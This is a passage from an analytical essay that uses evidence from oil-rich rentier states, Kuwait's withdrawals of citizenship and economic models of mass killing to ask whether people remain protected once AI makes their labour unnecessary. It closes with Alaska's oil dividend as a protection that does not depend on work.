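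Whether people died after their work lost its value depended on the other terms of the inequality. Highland tenants and station workers lived under states that punished murder, and they had somewhere to go. The San and the Tasmanians occupied land that settlers wanted for livestock, and colonial governments either approved of killing them or failed to stop it. German officials placed a negative value on the lives of Jews and disabled people, and for Jews no likely amount of output could have offset it. These differences favor the views that emphasize law and how much rulers care about people, though the Cherokee also had the law on their side and were still forced off their land.

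The cases give weaker support to Thompson's argument that a patient ruler profits from living subjects. He treats the ruler as a single decision-maker who bears the whole loss when people die. Ögedei nearly fits that description, at least in the account left by his adviser's admirers. The Seljuk cavalry and the companies that leased convicts do not, because they could use people up while someone else bore the loss. An AI system that controlled its own forces would have less trouble with disobedient soldiers than Tughril did. But if machines could do a person's work for less than the person's upkeep, everyone would be cheap to replace, and useful work protected people least when they were cheap to replace.

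Like England's Jews and the Cherokee, most of the people killed in these cases belonged to groups that the rest of the population regarded as foreign or inferior. The killings are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a ruler stopped needing nearly everyone at once, including the families of his own soldiers and officials.

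## How governments that live on oil treat their people

Some governments already live on income that few of their people help to produce. A country with a large oil field can earn billions from the work of a few thousand people, many of them foreigners, and its government can pay for an army and a civil service without taxing anyone's wages. These states are better evidence than conquests or colonies of what happens when a ruler stops needing most of the population, because the people the ruler doesn't need include the country's own citizens.

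In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier states" for countries that regularly receive large rents from abroad. He was writing about Iran, where foreign companies sold the oil and the government could spend more each year without making its people more productive. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani turned the idea into a theory of politics in their 1987 book *The Rentier State*. A government that lives on taxes has to bargain with taxpayers, who want a say in how it spends their money. If it lives on oil instead, it can offer people low taxes and free services and expect them to stay out of politics in return.

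The theory makes a clear prediction only about political power. It is ambiguous about investment in people, since a government might buy acceptance with schools and hospitals. It gives no reason to expect governments to kill their people. The evidence on the "resource curse" differs greatly between democracy, investment in people and their survival, though writers on AI often treat it as one finding.

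### Democracy

In a 2001 article, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of crops did not. He found some support for three explanations: that governments used low taxes and handouts to reduce demands for democracy, that they spent oil money on their security forces, and that growth from oil did little to educate people or move them into modern jobs.

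Such comparisons can mislead, because a country that depends on oil may be undemocratic for reasons that predate its dependence. A badly run economy produces little besides oil, so oil makes up more of its exports. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. Countries generally did not, and in some tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

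Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 using the same data. Before the 1970s, they argued, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments captured it only when they nationalized the industry and prices rose. Looking separately at the years after that change, they found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy. This fits the theory well, since a government can't live on profits that someone else collects. But they chose the dividing line after seeing the first result, so this is a weaker test of the theory than if they had predicted the difference in advance.

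In *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), the economist Brock Smith avoided some of these problems by studying 17 countries that produced almost no oil, gas or diamonds in 1950 and later produced a lot. He compared them with countries in the same region that stayed poor in resources. Outside the rich democracies, he estimated that the discoveries lowered a country's score on a 21-point democracy scale by about 1.4 points. Only nine countries had the data for this estimate, and it is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

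In the same study, 32 countries in Africa and the Middle East without large resources were not democracies in 1970, and 16 of them had become democracies by 2008. None of the 8 newly resource-rich autocracies did. With an independent 50% chance each, the probability that all 8 would remain undemocratic would have been 1 in 256. But the cases were not really independent, since half were Arab states, in a region where few governments of any kind became democratic.

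These countries had little democracy when the oil arrived, and they stayed that way while many of their neighbors became more democratic after the Cold War. Ross similarly concluded in a 2015 review that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Anar Ahmadov's 2014 analysis, which pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies, found that more oil tends to go with less democracy, but that the link varies by region. The evidence that oil money overturns established democracies is much weaker. If income from AI has similar effects, it would be most dangerous for people who have not yet won political rights.

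### Schools and clinics

Early studies found poor living standards in countries that depended on oil. Oxfam's *Extractive Sectors and the Poor* (2002) reported that these countries spent little on health care, sent fewer children to school and lost unusually many children to disease and hunger. Nigeria became the standard example. Its oil revenue per person rose from $33 in 1965 to $325 in 2000, while average income stayed at around $1,100 (Ploeg 2011, *Natural Resources*).

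Part of this pattern comes from measuring how much a country depends on oil instead of how much oil it produces per person. If two countries pump the same amount of oil per person but only one has a thriving textile industry, the other looks more dependent on oil only because it is poorer. A study that measures dependence will link oil to poverty even if oil has made both countries richer.

Smith measured production per person and found more positive results. After extraction began, average schooling in the newly resource-rich developing countries rose by 0.89 years more than in comparable countries. The resource-rich group had less schooling than other developing countries in 1950 and ended with slightly more. Income per person rose by about 36 percent across all 17 countries, though the part of the economy outside oil and gas did worse than expected.

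This is a serious problem for the claim that governments invest in people only when they need their work. It doesn't refute the claim, because the extra income would have let parents pay for more schooling themselves, and the government might have built even more schools if it had depended on skilled workers for revenue. But it suggests that a richer government can spend more on people even as its financial reason to do so weakens.

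### Do more children live or die?

Of the outcomes in this research, child mortality comes closest to measuring survival. Children die when nobody provides clean water, vaccines or a clinic, so it mostly reflects neglect rather than deliberate killing. The main studies seem to contradict one another.

Cotet and Tsui (2013), in *Oil, Growth, and Health*, found that oil production was associated with lower infant mortality and longer lives across about 150 countries. Wigley (2017), in *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011*, found that, among 167 countries, oil-poor ones did better than oil-rich ones at reducing deaths among children under five. Wigley argues that a government with oil revenue has less incentive to keep children healthy, an explanation close to Drago and Laine's intelligence curse.

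Both findings could be true. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 infants die in a poor country. Oil then triples the country's income and the number falls to 60, but only 30 die in other countries with the same income. A study that doesn't adjust for income can therefore find that oil reduced infant deaths, while a study that does adjust can find more deaths than expected for the country's income. Oxfam made the comparison with equally rich countries when it called living standards in oil states too low for their incomes.

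Timing may explain more of the disagreement. *Oil discoveries and gender inequality* (Grecu and Bataille, 2022) tracks what happened in 136 countries from 1951 to 2010 after each discovery of a giant field, one with at least 500 million barrels. Infant deaths rose by almost 4 per 1,000 births in the year of discovery and by about 2 per 1,000 two to four years later, in countries where the average was about 80. The effect then disappeared, and it may have reversed after nine or ten years.

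The early rise in infant deaths is weak evidence that oil revenue makes rulers careless about children. Production usually starts between two and ten years after a discovery, so most of these infants died before the government had much oil to sell. Grecu and Bataille suspect that men took jobs in the oil fields and women took over the men's other tasks, which left the women less time for their children. Once the money arrived, governments could spend more on health and families had more to live on.

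Smith found that infant mortality in 12 developing countries fell by 11 per 1,000 births after oil extraction began, compared with similar countries. But the decline started before extraction, so something else may have caused it. When he matched 11 of the countries individually with similar ones, mortality fell in 6, rose in 3 and barely changed in 2.

How much oil harms a population may depend on how long its ruler expects to stay in power. In *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?*, Bellinger and Fails studied only non-democracies and found that oil harmed children most where leaders expected a short time in power. These leaders had more reason to spend the money on supporters who could soon help them stay in office than on clinics that would save lives over a decade. The finding fits selectorate theory as well as it fits Olson's argument about impatient rulers.

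None of these studies found that oil wealth generally causes survival rates to collapse. The worst average effect they found was a temporary rise of a few infant deaths per 1,000. Averages can hide terrible exceptions, and children in oil states have died when their governments could easily have saved them. But on this evidence, when rulers don't need to tax their people, the more consistent result is that people gain less from new wealth, not that they end up worse off than before.

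### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and the Gulf

The differences between oil states are larger than the average effect of oil. The table gives rounded United Nations estimates of how many children die before age five.

| | Deaths per 1,000 births, 1990 | Deaths per 1,000 births, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 9 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 45 | 6 |
| Oman | 40 | 10 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 180 | 70 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa as a whole | 180 | 70 |

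Equatorial Guinea found large amounts of oil in the 1990s and was for a time one of Africa's richest countries per person, but its children gained about as much as those across the region, most of which had no such windfall. Teodoro Obiang has been president since 1979, and his family and allies took much of the money. One of his sons, who is vice president, bought a mansion in Malibu and a collection of sports cars. Smith calls the record there and in Nigeria a failed opportunity more than a curse, because infant mortality in both countries was already among the world's worst before they had oil.

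Norway had elections, strong unions and a competent tax office long before it found oil in 1969. Its government put much of the oil revenue into a fund, now worth roughly $2 trillion, and aims to spend no more than about 3 percent of it in a normal year. Three percent is nearly $11,000 a year for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Norway is an example of how a democracy can handle a windfall. But because Norwegians had secured their claims on the state before the oil money arrived, and most of them still work and pay taxes, it doesn't show whether a democracy could manage without workers.

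Saudi Arabia and Oman are more informative, because their rulers did not face elections. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme ranked 135 countries by their progress in health, schooling and income since 1970, and Oman came first and Saudi Arabia fifth. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, when the country had only a few schools, and spent oil money on teachers, clinics and roads. He could not have paid for any of this by taxing his subjects, and he did not need to give them a vote in return.

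These results contradict a claim in *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil-rich states and says that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty," but gives no poverty figures. A UN commission estimated that about 14 percent of Saudis and 10 percent of Omanis were poor in 2021, using poverty lines based on each country's living costs and set well above bare survival.

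The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela. In a survey by Venezuelan universities, about three-quarters of people had too little income to buy basic food in 2021, and a little over a third in 2024. But Venezuela's poverty came with the loss of its oil income. Oil production fell from about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2015 to around half a million in 2020, after years of mismanagement and then American sanctions. Venezuela shows the danger of relying on a government with one source of money, rather than a government with plenty of money choosing not to share it.

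### Jobs as a way of paying people

Gulf governments have shared much of their oil income by employing their citizens. In 2001 the public sector employed more than 60 percent of working nationals in most Gulf states and 90 percent in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026). Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones. Public jobs have offered security, higher pay and lighter work, and many young people have preferred to stay unemployed until one became available.

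A government that pays a clerk $40,000 a year for work worth $10,000 is giving away $30,000. If an AI system learned to do the clerk's job, the government would lose its reason to pay the $10,000 but keep whatever reason it had for giving away the rest. Automation might therefore threaten a Gulf civil servant less than an office worker at a private firm, who earns roughly what the work is worth.

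Fear of revolt is one likely reason for the payments. On January 17, 2011, three days after Tunisia's president fled, Kuwait announced a grant of 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) for every citizen and free basic foods for 14 months. Officially, this marked the anniversaries of independence and of liberation from Iraq. In February and March, Saudi Arabia promised to spend about $130 billion over several years, or nearly $7,000 per citizen. The plans included 500,000 homes and unemployment benefits, but also 60,000 new jobs in the ministry that runs the police. Bahrain's king promised each family 1,000 Bahraini dinars, but mass protests began a few days later.

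Qatar had no serious protests in 2011, yet that September its government raised civil servants' pay by 60 percent and military officers' pay by up to 120 percent. The larger raise for officers suggests that the emir was thinking about whose support he needed, while the raise for civil servants may have owed as much to custom and Qatar's enormous income from gas. Because the government could afford both raises, it is hard to tell how far fear or generosity motivated them.

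### Those who do the work

Most of the foreign workers on whom Gulf economies depend have received none of this. They build the towers, staff the hospitals and clean the houses. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's residents and close to nine-tenths of Qatar's. Under the sponsorship system known as kafala, an employer controls a foreign worker's right to stay in the country. Several governments have loosened these rules, but a migrant who loses a job usually still has to find another quickly or leave.

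Governments that live on oil treat citizens better than migrants, even though the migrants do more of the useful work. A citizen with little to do in a ministry gets subsidized housing, free health care and a pension, while a migrant construction worker whose labor the country needs may struggle to collect unpaid wages. Citizens have family ties to one another and to the police and army, and some could threaten the ruler. Migrants come from many countries and often can't legally form unions, and employers can replace them cheaply from a labor market of hundreds of millions. A ruler can therefore need migrants' work without needing any particular migrant, as was the case with leased convicts in the American South.

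Being useful has given even skilled, long-settled migrants little security. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, about 400,000 Palestinians lived there, many of them teachers, engineers and officials who had helped build the state. Palestinian leaders sided with Saddam Hussein, and after the war Kuwait drove out most of the Palestinians who were still there. Kuwait's economy badly needed such people at the time, and it hired Egyptians and others to replace them.

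The contrast has limits because most migrants chose to come, many earn several times what they could at home, and they can usually leave, unlike a subject population in the full sense. The citizens' case is more instructive because their comfort comes from belonging to a group that the ruler has decided to support.

### How Kuwait shrank its citizenry

That membership has proved less secure than it looked. Kuwait has withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people since 2024. The withdrawals began a few months after a new emir, Mishal al-Ahmad, came to power, and he suspended parliament in May 2024. The government has published no total, but GCHR's *Kuwait* (2026), a September statement by a Gulf human rights group, cites an estimate of more than 71,059 people, or nearly 5 percent of about 1.5 million citizens. With their dependents and descendants, the number affected may reach 250,000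 to 300,000.

Earlier counts were lower and do not rise steadily over time. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) put the total above 50,000 in April, while Global Voices' *Deprivation of nationality in the Gulf* (2026) reported more than 42,000 in July. The withdrawals have continued. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reported that Kuwait took citizenship from another 415 people in October, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported 33 more in early December.

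Foreign women who became Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men have suffered most. The campaign covers wives who gained citizenship as far back as 1987. The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'* cites official data that 38,505 women gained citizenship through marriage between 1993 and 2020, so wives could account for around half of the total. Many had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti and are now stateless. People who lose their citizenship can also lose their passports, jobs, schooling and health care, and Kuwaiti courts have generally refused to review decisions to revoke it.

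Kuwait's government says it is correcting fraud and enforcing a ban on dual nationality, and that it is reviewing every citizen's file, including those of ministers and members of parliament. Those reasons explain some cases, but it has also taken citizenship from people whom the state had honored for their services. Jadaliyya's *Denaturalization in Kuwait*, a discussion among scholars, mentions a goalkeeper from the 1982 World Cup team and a late commander of the emir's guard, whose dependents lost their citizenship with his. The October list included a billionaire, so neither past service nor great wealth guaranteed that a person would keep their citizenship.

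One of the scholars, Saher Sawdawi, thinks the only thing these people have in common is that they are expendable, since the state once wanted each of them and no longer does. Another, Claire Beaugrand, argues that the emir wants a smaller body of citizens, defined by loyalty and descent through the male line, with first claim on the country's wealth. In her view, he is also reversing the rise of tribal and middle-class families, whose members of parliament had demanded a larger share of the oil money.

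Oil makes such a project financially sensible in a way it would not be in most countries. Suppose a government sets aside $30 billion a year for 1.5 million citizens, or $20,000 each. If 300,000 of them lose their share, the rest can have $25,000 each. A state that lived on income tax would lose revenue by driving workers out, but Kuwait has no personal income tax. There is no direct evidence that the emir made this calculation, and descent and loyalty seem to better explain whom he chose.

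Kuwait's government slowed its withdrawals of citizenship in early 2026, during the war involving Iran. ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) says that the government resumed them soon after the ceasefire and withdrew the nationality of more than 2,000 people in a single batch. A ruler under attack has good reason not to make enemies at home, but officials may have slowed the withdrawals only because they were busy.

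Kuwait is probably the most worrying case in the Gulf for people who hope to live on dividends or a basic income after automation. Kuwaitis had one of the world's most generous claims on a state, and their constitution gave them an elected parliament with real power. The emir suspended the parliament and then reduced the number of people with a claim. He did not kill those he removed, and most of them still live in Kuwait, but they now depend on decisions they have no reliable way to challenge.

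### Where oil and AI differ

An oil state depends heavily on a small number of workers. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike against the shah, and production fell from about 6 million barrels a day to less than 1 million. Iran, which had inspired the theory of the rentier state, had a revolution within months, partly because its government could not do without this small group of employees. If data centers ran and repaired themselves, no employees could put that kind of pressure on a government by striking.

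Gulf rulers also need soldiers and officials, as Drago and Laine acknowledge, and even a soldier recruited abroad can refuse an order or go home. All of the evidence on oil therefore comes from rulers who needed some labor, though much less than other rulers did.

Oil states sell mostly to countries that depend on their own people's work. Those countries can impose sanctions, take in refugees and send help. They also invented the vaccines and trained many of the doctors that cut child mortality in the Gulf. Kuwait exists today because a coalition led by the United States drove out the Iraqi army in 1991. Beaugrand argues that the rescue made Kuwait's rulers sensitive to foreign opinion, and that they felt freer to withdraw citizenship once the world's attention had turned to other wars. If AI spread everywhere, there might be no powerful countries left that needed their own people, and less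 outside pressure of this kind.

The oil evidence also leaves out the danger that Duvenaud and Barnett worry about most, which is that rulers will want the land and energy people live on. A well takes up little land, so most people in an oil state aren't living on anything their ruler wants. In terms of the inequality, oil removes the ruler's gain from taxing people but barely changes the gain from putting their land and energy to other uses. In the Niger Delta, where oil did lie under people's homes, they lost farmland and fishing grounds to pollution, and Nigeria's military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others in 1995 after they led protests. Machines that needed ever more land and power could leave far more people living on something their rulers want.

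Some differences between oil and AI favor people in an AI economy. The oil states where citizens live comfortably are mostly those with a lot of oil and few citizens. Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, could not pay benefits as high as Qatar's even if its government were honest. Income from AI could grow until it supported a large population as easily as Qatar's gas supports a small one. It also need not follow the price of oil, which has repeatedly forced governments to cut spending on people when it fell.

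### Tests that researchers could run

The dispute over child mortality should be the easiest to resolve. Researchers could estimate the effect of oil in one set of countries, with and without adjusting for income, and separate the years before production began from the years after. If oil-rich countries had higher child mortality only after the adjustment, their governments would have shared too little of the gain. If children died at higher rates than they would have without the oil, and this continued after the revenue arrived, the case that rulers neglect people they don't need would be much stronger.

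After a crash in oil prices cut its income in 2014, Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but its rulers did not offer elections in return. They did let women drive and made it easier for them to take jobs, and the share of women working or looking for work rose from under 20 percent to about 35 percent. This example suggests that a ruler who needs more workers may grant freedoms that help people work, but no political power. Other oil states will face the same choice as demand for oil declines, and researchers could compare what each concedes.

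Kuwait could provide the best evidence on whether work or citizenship protects people, because many of those who lost their citizenship there can still do the same jobs as before. Researchers could follow them alongside similar people who remained citizens, and record who keeps a job, a home and access to a doctor. If the two groups' lives diverge widely while their work stays the same, citizenship was protecting them. If employers and ministries keep the former citizens they need, being useful still gives people some protection, even in a state that lives on oil.

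## Does income that needs no labor make mass killing more likely?

Child mortality in oil states shows how rulers neglect people, but it is little evidence of how often they decide to kill them. Mass killings are rare, and a ruler has to order or at least allow them. Even so, Anderton and Brauer (2021), in *Mass Atrocities and Their Prevention*, count about 100 million deaths from mass atrocities since 1900, a figure they call conservative. If rulers are readier to kill people whose work they don't need, the pattern of these killings should show some sign of it.

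*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) makes the most developed argument that income that needs no labor makes mass killing more likely. It models when a group in power would gain by killing its rivals, and tests the model on half a century of data.

### An income to fight over

Two groups share a country. Each year the country receives income from their work and a fixed income from a resource such as oil. The group in power proposes how to divide the total, and either group can go to war instead. War destroys some of the wealth. The winner takes power and whatever is left, then decides how many of the losers to kill. By killing them, the winner loses everything they would have produced in later years, but also ends their claim on the resource income and their chance of winning a later war.

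Peace is hard to keep because a ruling group that spares its rivals may lose to them later. It has little reason to trust their promise of mercy, because nobody could hold them to it after they won. War and mass killing can therefore happen in the model even when both groups settle on the best arrangement open to them.

Peace holds only if

resource income ≤ (d − bN)(1 − δ) + δbNj

where d is the destruction war causes, b is output per person, N is the whole population, Nj is the size of the ruling group and δ is the discount factor.

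Labor appears twice in this condition, with opposite effects. A winner can seize this year's output, bN, which makes war more attractive. The last term reflects what the ruling group would produce in later years, which its rivals would lose if they overthrew and killed it. When both groups are patient, this later output matters much more than one year's loot.

The table shows the highest resource income at which peace holds, for a population of 100, a ruling group of 60 and a war that destroys 50.

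| Output per person | Patient groups (discount factor 0.95) | Impatient groups (discount factor 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 23 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 25 |

As with the single household, patience protects people who produce but endangers those who don't. A tenfold fall in what people produce cuts the limit to about a seventh of its earlier level for patient groups, but raises it for impatient groups because there is less to loot.

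### When work is worth nothing

Esteban and colleagues were writing about countries with oil, gas and diamonds, where people's work still had some value. Setting output per person to zero, and putting income from machines in place of oil, is an extension that they did not make themselves. The condition then shrinks to

resource income ≤ d(1 − δ)

and only the cost of war restrains the ruler. With a discount factor of 0.95, war would have to destroy 20 times the yearly resource income to be a deterrent. If machines bring in 50 a year, that is 1,000. Fighting that merely interrupted production for a year wouldn't come close. It would have to wreck the power stations and data centers themselves, and automated forces might be able to win without doing so.

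This alarming result depends on the other group having some power. In the model, the ruler gains by killing because that group could win a war, or has to receive a share so that it won't start one. If people could neither threaten the ruler nor enforce a claim, the ruler would keep all the income from the machines whether they lived or died. Such a ruler might let them starve, or want their land, but the model gives no further reason to kill them. The people in most danger would be those whose work had lost its value but who still had enough power to be rivals. That may describe the first years after automation better than the later ones.

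The model also treats killing and expulsion alike. In the first version of the paper, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) explain that they mean the model to cover forced displacement too, because killing and displacement both shrink a rival group.

### A promise that raises the danger

Suppose that the law, or pressure from abroad, guarantees the other group some fraction of what it would get if everyone in the country received an equal share. Esteban and colleagues find that, where nothing limits the killing itself, a guarantee like this keeps the peace only if the fraction is below

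δbN / (bN + resource income)

Suppose a person produces b a year, and the guarantee costs the ruler the promised fraction of an equal share. Killing her saves that payment at once but loses her output only from next year, since she has already done this year's work. The ruler gains by killing her if the payment is more than δb.

With 100 people, a resource income of 50 and a discount factor of 0.95, the limit on the guarantee is 63 percent of an equal share when output per person is 1, and 16 percent when output per person is 0.1. When output is zero, the limit is also zero, so any guarantee gives the ruler a reason to remove the people it was meant to help.

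Their 2010 version describes this as a ruling group choosing to "substitute discrimination with elimination," and gives Darfur as an example. In the early 2000s, Sudan was earning more from oil, and the elections it expected would have given rival groups a larger claim on the money. Foreign governments, meanwhile, hesitated to intervene.

The result holds only in the unusual case where someone is strong enough to make the ruler pay but not to stop the ruler from killing. A court that can enforce pension payments can usually also try people for murder. Foreign governments are in this position more often, because they can tie aid to the treatment of a minority even when they are unwilling to send troops. In a later chapter, *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016) conclude that judging minimum standards or threats of intervention requires considering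 a country's economy and social divisions. A partial limit on killing can also backfire, because a ruler who cannot eliminate a rival group may kill as many of its members as the limit allows, so that the survivors are weaker in the next war.

How much a ruler gains by getting rid of people also depends on whether they are promised a share of income or fixed upkeep. If 40 people are entitled to a fifth of all income, they cost the ruler 20 when income is 100 and 200 when it is 1,000. If they need only upkeep of 0.1 each, they cost 4 either way. Writers who expect people to be cheap to keep usually have something like fixed upkeep in mind, whereas the groups in this model bargain over a share of all income. In a growing economy, a share would make people much richer than fixed upkeep, but it would also give a hostile ruler more to gain by getting rid of them.

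### Oil, timber and diamonds

To test the model, Esteban and colleagues compared countries from 1960 to 2007. They estimated that the yearly risk of mass killing was 3.3 percent in a country without oil and 5.9 percent, almost 80 percent higher, in one where oil made up 75 percent of output. However, very few countries depend so heavily on oil, and even those would have no mass killing in about 94 years out of 100.

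Timber showed no such effect. Like oil, it is a natural resource that governments can tax and companies can export, but local workers have to cut and haul it. This contrast is probably the study's best evidence that the need for labor matters, since natural wealth in general would not explain it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because timber also brings in far less money than oil, so there is less reason to kill for it.

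Diamonds fit this argument less well. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler 2016) reviews the large statistical studies, including one by Querido on African governments' violence against civilians. Querido found that the risk was higher in countries with alluvial diamonds, which large numbers of people dig by hand from riverbeds and gravel. If needing workers protected people, these diamonds should have had the same association with violence as timber. Perhaps diggers, like leased convicts in the American South, are too easy to coerce and replace for their work to protect them.

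Esteban and colleagues also compared ethnic groups. Small groups living on resource-rich land were more likely to be victims. This fits the model, since killing a small group loses few workers, but a simpler explanation is that small groups are easier to attack. More surprisingly, groups on fertile soil also faced a higher risk. Good soil makes farmers more productive, which should protect them if the ruler values their labor. But it also makes their land more worth taking, and the land seems to have mattered more. This finding is more directly relevant than the oil result to Duvenaud's and Barnett's worry about competition for land.

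### How much the numbers can bear

Other researchers have found mixed evidence of a link with resources. Hoeffler reports that Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, who studied genocides from 1960 to 1999, found no significant relationship with resource income, while Besançon found some evidence of one over almost the same years. A Stanley Foundation analysis cites Lederman and Maloney's conclusion that the evidence is too thin to show that minerals cause violence of any kind, and adds that the question is even harder to answer for mass atrocities.

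The comparison between countries does not use country fixed effects, so the estimate partly reflects lasting differences between places like Iraq and places like Denmark. Fixed effects would compare each country only with itself over time, much as Haber and Menaldo did for democracy. That would be difficult for mass killing, because most countries have never had one and would show no change to explain. The direction of cause is uncertain too. A government that massacres people may also ruin its farms and factories, which leaves oil as a larger share of the remaining economy.

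The test of labor productivity is weaker than the test of oil. Esteban and colleagues measure labor productivity by income per person, and poorer countries did have a higher risk of mass killing. But poor countries also tend to have weaker courts, undisciplined armies and less democracy. In a study of state killings from 1820 to 1998, Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat found that income and democracy were correlated closely enough (0.55) to make their effects hard to separate. Hoeffler sees only weak evidence overall that richer countries have fewer mass atrocities.

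Even a strong result for income would be of limited use for predicting what happens after automation. In the past, countries where a day's work produced little were poor. An automated country could be extremely rich while its people's work was worth almost nothing. The data contain no such country, though the Gulf monarchies come closest. Saudi Arabia and Qatar had far more oil income per person than Iraq or Sudan, but mass killings took place in Iraq and Sudan. One difference is that the Iraqi and Sudanese governments were fighting armed rebels.

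### Killing to win a war

According to Hoeffler, about 93 percent of the mass atrocities committed between 1900 and 2013 happened during periods of civil war. In the 2010 version of their paper, Esteban and colleagues count mass killings in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, but in none of 23 wars between states. They argue that the two sides in a civil war have to share one national budget when it ends, so the number of survivors on the losing side affects how much the winner keeps, whereas a defeated foreign country has no claim on the winner's budget.

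Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay offer a military explanation. They studied 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 and found that mass killing was more likely when a government faced guerrillas, especially strong ones with wide support. They argue that guerrillas depend on civilians for food, shelter and information, so a government that can't find the fighters may attack the people who supply them.

Governments and rebels usually need civilians, which gives both some reason not to terrorize them. Hoeffler argues that money from outside can remove this restraint. In earlier work on Africa, Azam and Hoeffler found that countries that received more foreign aid produced more refugees, though donors may have sent aid because of the violence. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood found that rebels with money from foreign states had less reason to win civilians over and abused them more, though less so when their sponsor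 was a democracy. But Wood found no increase in violence when rebels funded themselves with gemstones or drugs. Who supplies the money, and what they will tolerate, may matter as much as whether it comes from civilians.

Hoeffler also doubts that a struggle over resource wealth explains all the killings in Esteban and colleagues' data. The explanation fits governments, which can sell oil through international companies, but the data include killings by rebels, who rarely control a working oil field. This objection is fair for many events but weaker for most deaths. Between 1989 and 2017, governments killed about 1.9 million people in 36 mass atrocities, while other armed groups killed about 250,000 in another 39.

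The two explanations imply different dangers in a world without human labor. If rulers kill to keep an income for themselves, enormous profits from machines could tempt them to start a conflict. If outside income only removes a restraint, a ruler still needs some other motive, and the danger would be mainly in places already at war. Automation could even weaken one such motive, because a government would have less reason to attack villagers if rebels fought with drones and needed no food or recruits from the villages.

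Foreign aid might help tell the explanations apart. Like oil, it can pay for an army, but it is a poor prize because donors can stop sending it after a massacre. If aid raised the risk of mass killing as much as the same amount of oil money did, the loss of restraint would be the better explanation.

### Choosing the rival group

The model starts with two existing groups and assumes that neither values the other's lives. Other scholars think the most important question is how a ruler comes to see part of the population as an enemy. In a 2003 study, Barbara Harff examined countries that had suffered civil war, violent changes of regime or similar upheavals between 1955 and 1997. Genocide was more likely under autocracies, under leaders whose ideology excluded some groups, and where the elite came mainly from an ethnic minority. Countries that had already had a genocide or a political mass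 murder were more than three times as likely to have another. That is a larger difference than Esteban and colleagues found between countries with no oil and those that depended almost entirely on it, although the two studies measured different things.

The political scientist Scott Straus compared Rwanda and Sudan with Ivory Coast, Mali and Senegal, which went through serious crises without a genocide. He attributes much of the difference to how early leaders described the nation. Where they had presented it as belonging to one group, later leaders in a war could more easily treat everyone else as a threat. Ivory Coast's first president had promoted cooperation among ethnic groups. But the country's cocoa farms relied on migrants, so the absence of genocide there is also compatible with the view that the need for people's labor protected them.

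Strategy and ideology can work together. Oil may give a ruler something to gain from a smaller population, while ideas about who belongs determine which people the ruler considers removing. Those ideas would matter even more if nobody's work had any value. The ruling group's own members would then also produce nothing while claiming a share of the income, so a leader who cared only about money would gain by removing them too, once they were no longer needed to hold power. The model rules this out by treating the ruling group as a single player that cares about all its members, so it already assumes that people value some lives for reasons other than labor.

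## Protections that would not depend on labor

If people's work stopped protecting them, something else would have to change what a ruler gains or loses by keeping them alive. Writers on AI have proposed measures including dividends, taxes and limits on automated armies. Some of these would pay for people's upkeep, and others would make people harder to remove. A few would work only if people still had useful work to do or money to spend, so they would fail just when people needed them.

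### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, whether or not they work. Under a constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976, at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income goes into an investment fund. Spending the principal would require another amendment. The dividend comes from the fund's earnings, under a formula described in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. The state takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over five years and divides half of that amount equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $13 billion in five years, the dividends would total about $1.37 billion.

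In 2016, when Alaska was short of money, the legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends from the state's Permanent Fund. Governor Bill Walker vetoed all but $695.65 million, and the legislature did not override him. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what the dividend formula would have paid. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment to the state constitution let the legislature permanently commit the fund's income to dividends, so that the governor could not veto them.

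The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the governor's veto in August 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids earmarking revenue because its framers wanted legislators and the governor to weigh spending priorities every year. The court held that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund from this ban, but not money coming out. Without another amendment, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs." The attorney general welcomed the clarity as the state tried to resolve its "fiscal crisis," according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017).

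The constitution therefore protects the fund much better than it protects the people who receive its dividends. Overriding a spending veto requires three-quarters of Alaska's 60 legislators, so a governor backed by 16 of them can cut the dividend. Spending the principal would require approval from two-thirds of each chamber and a majority of voters.

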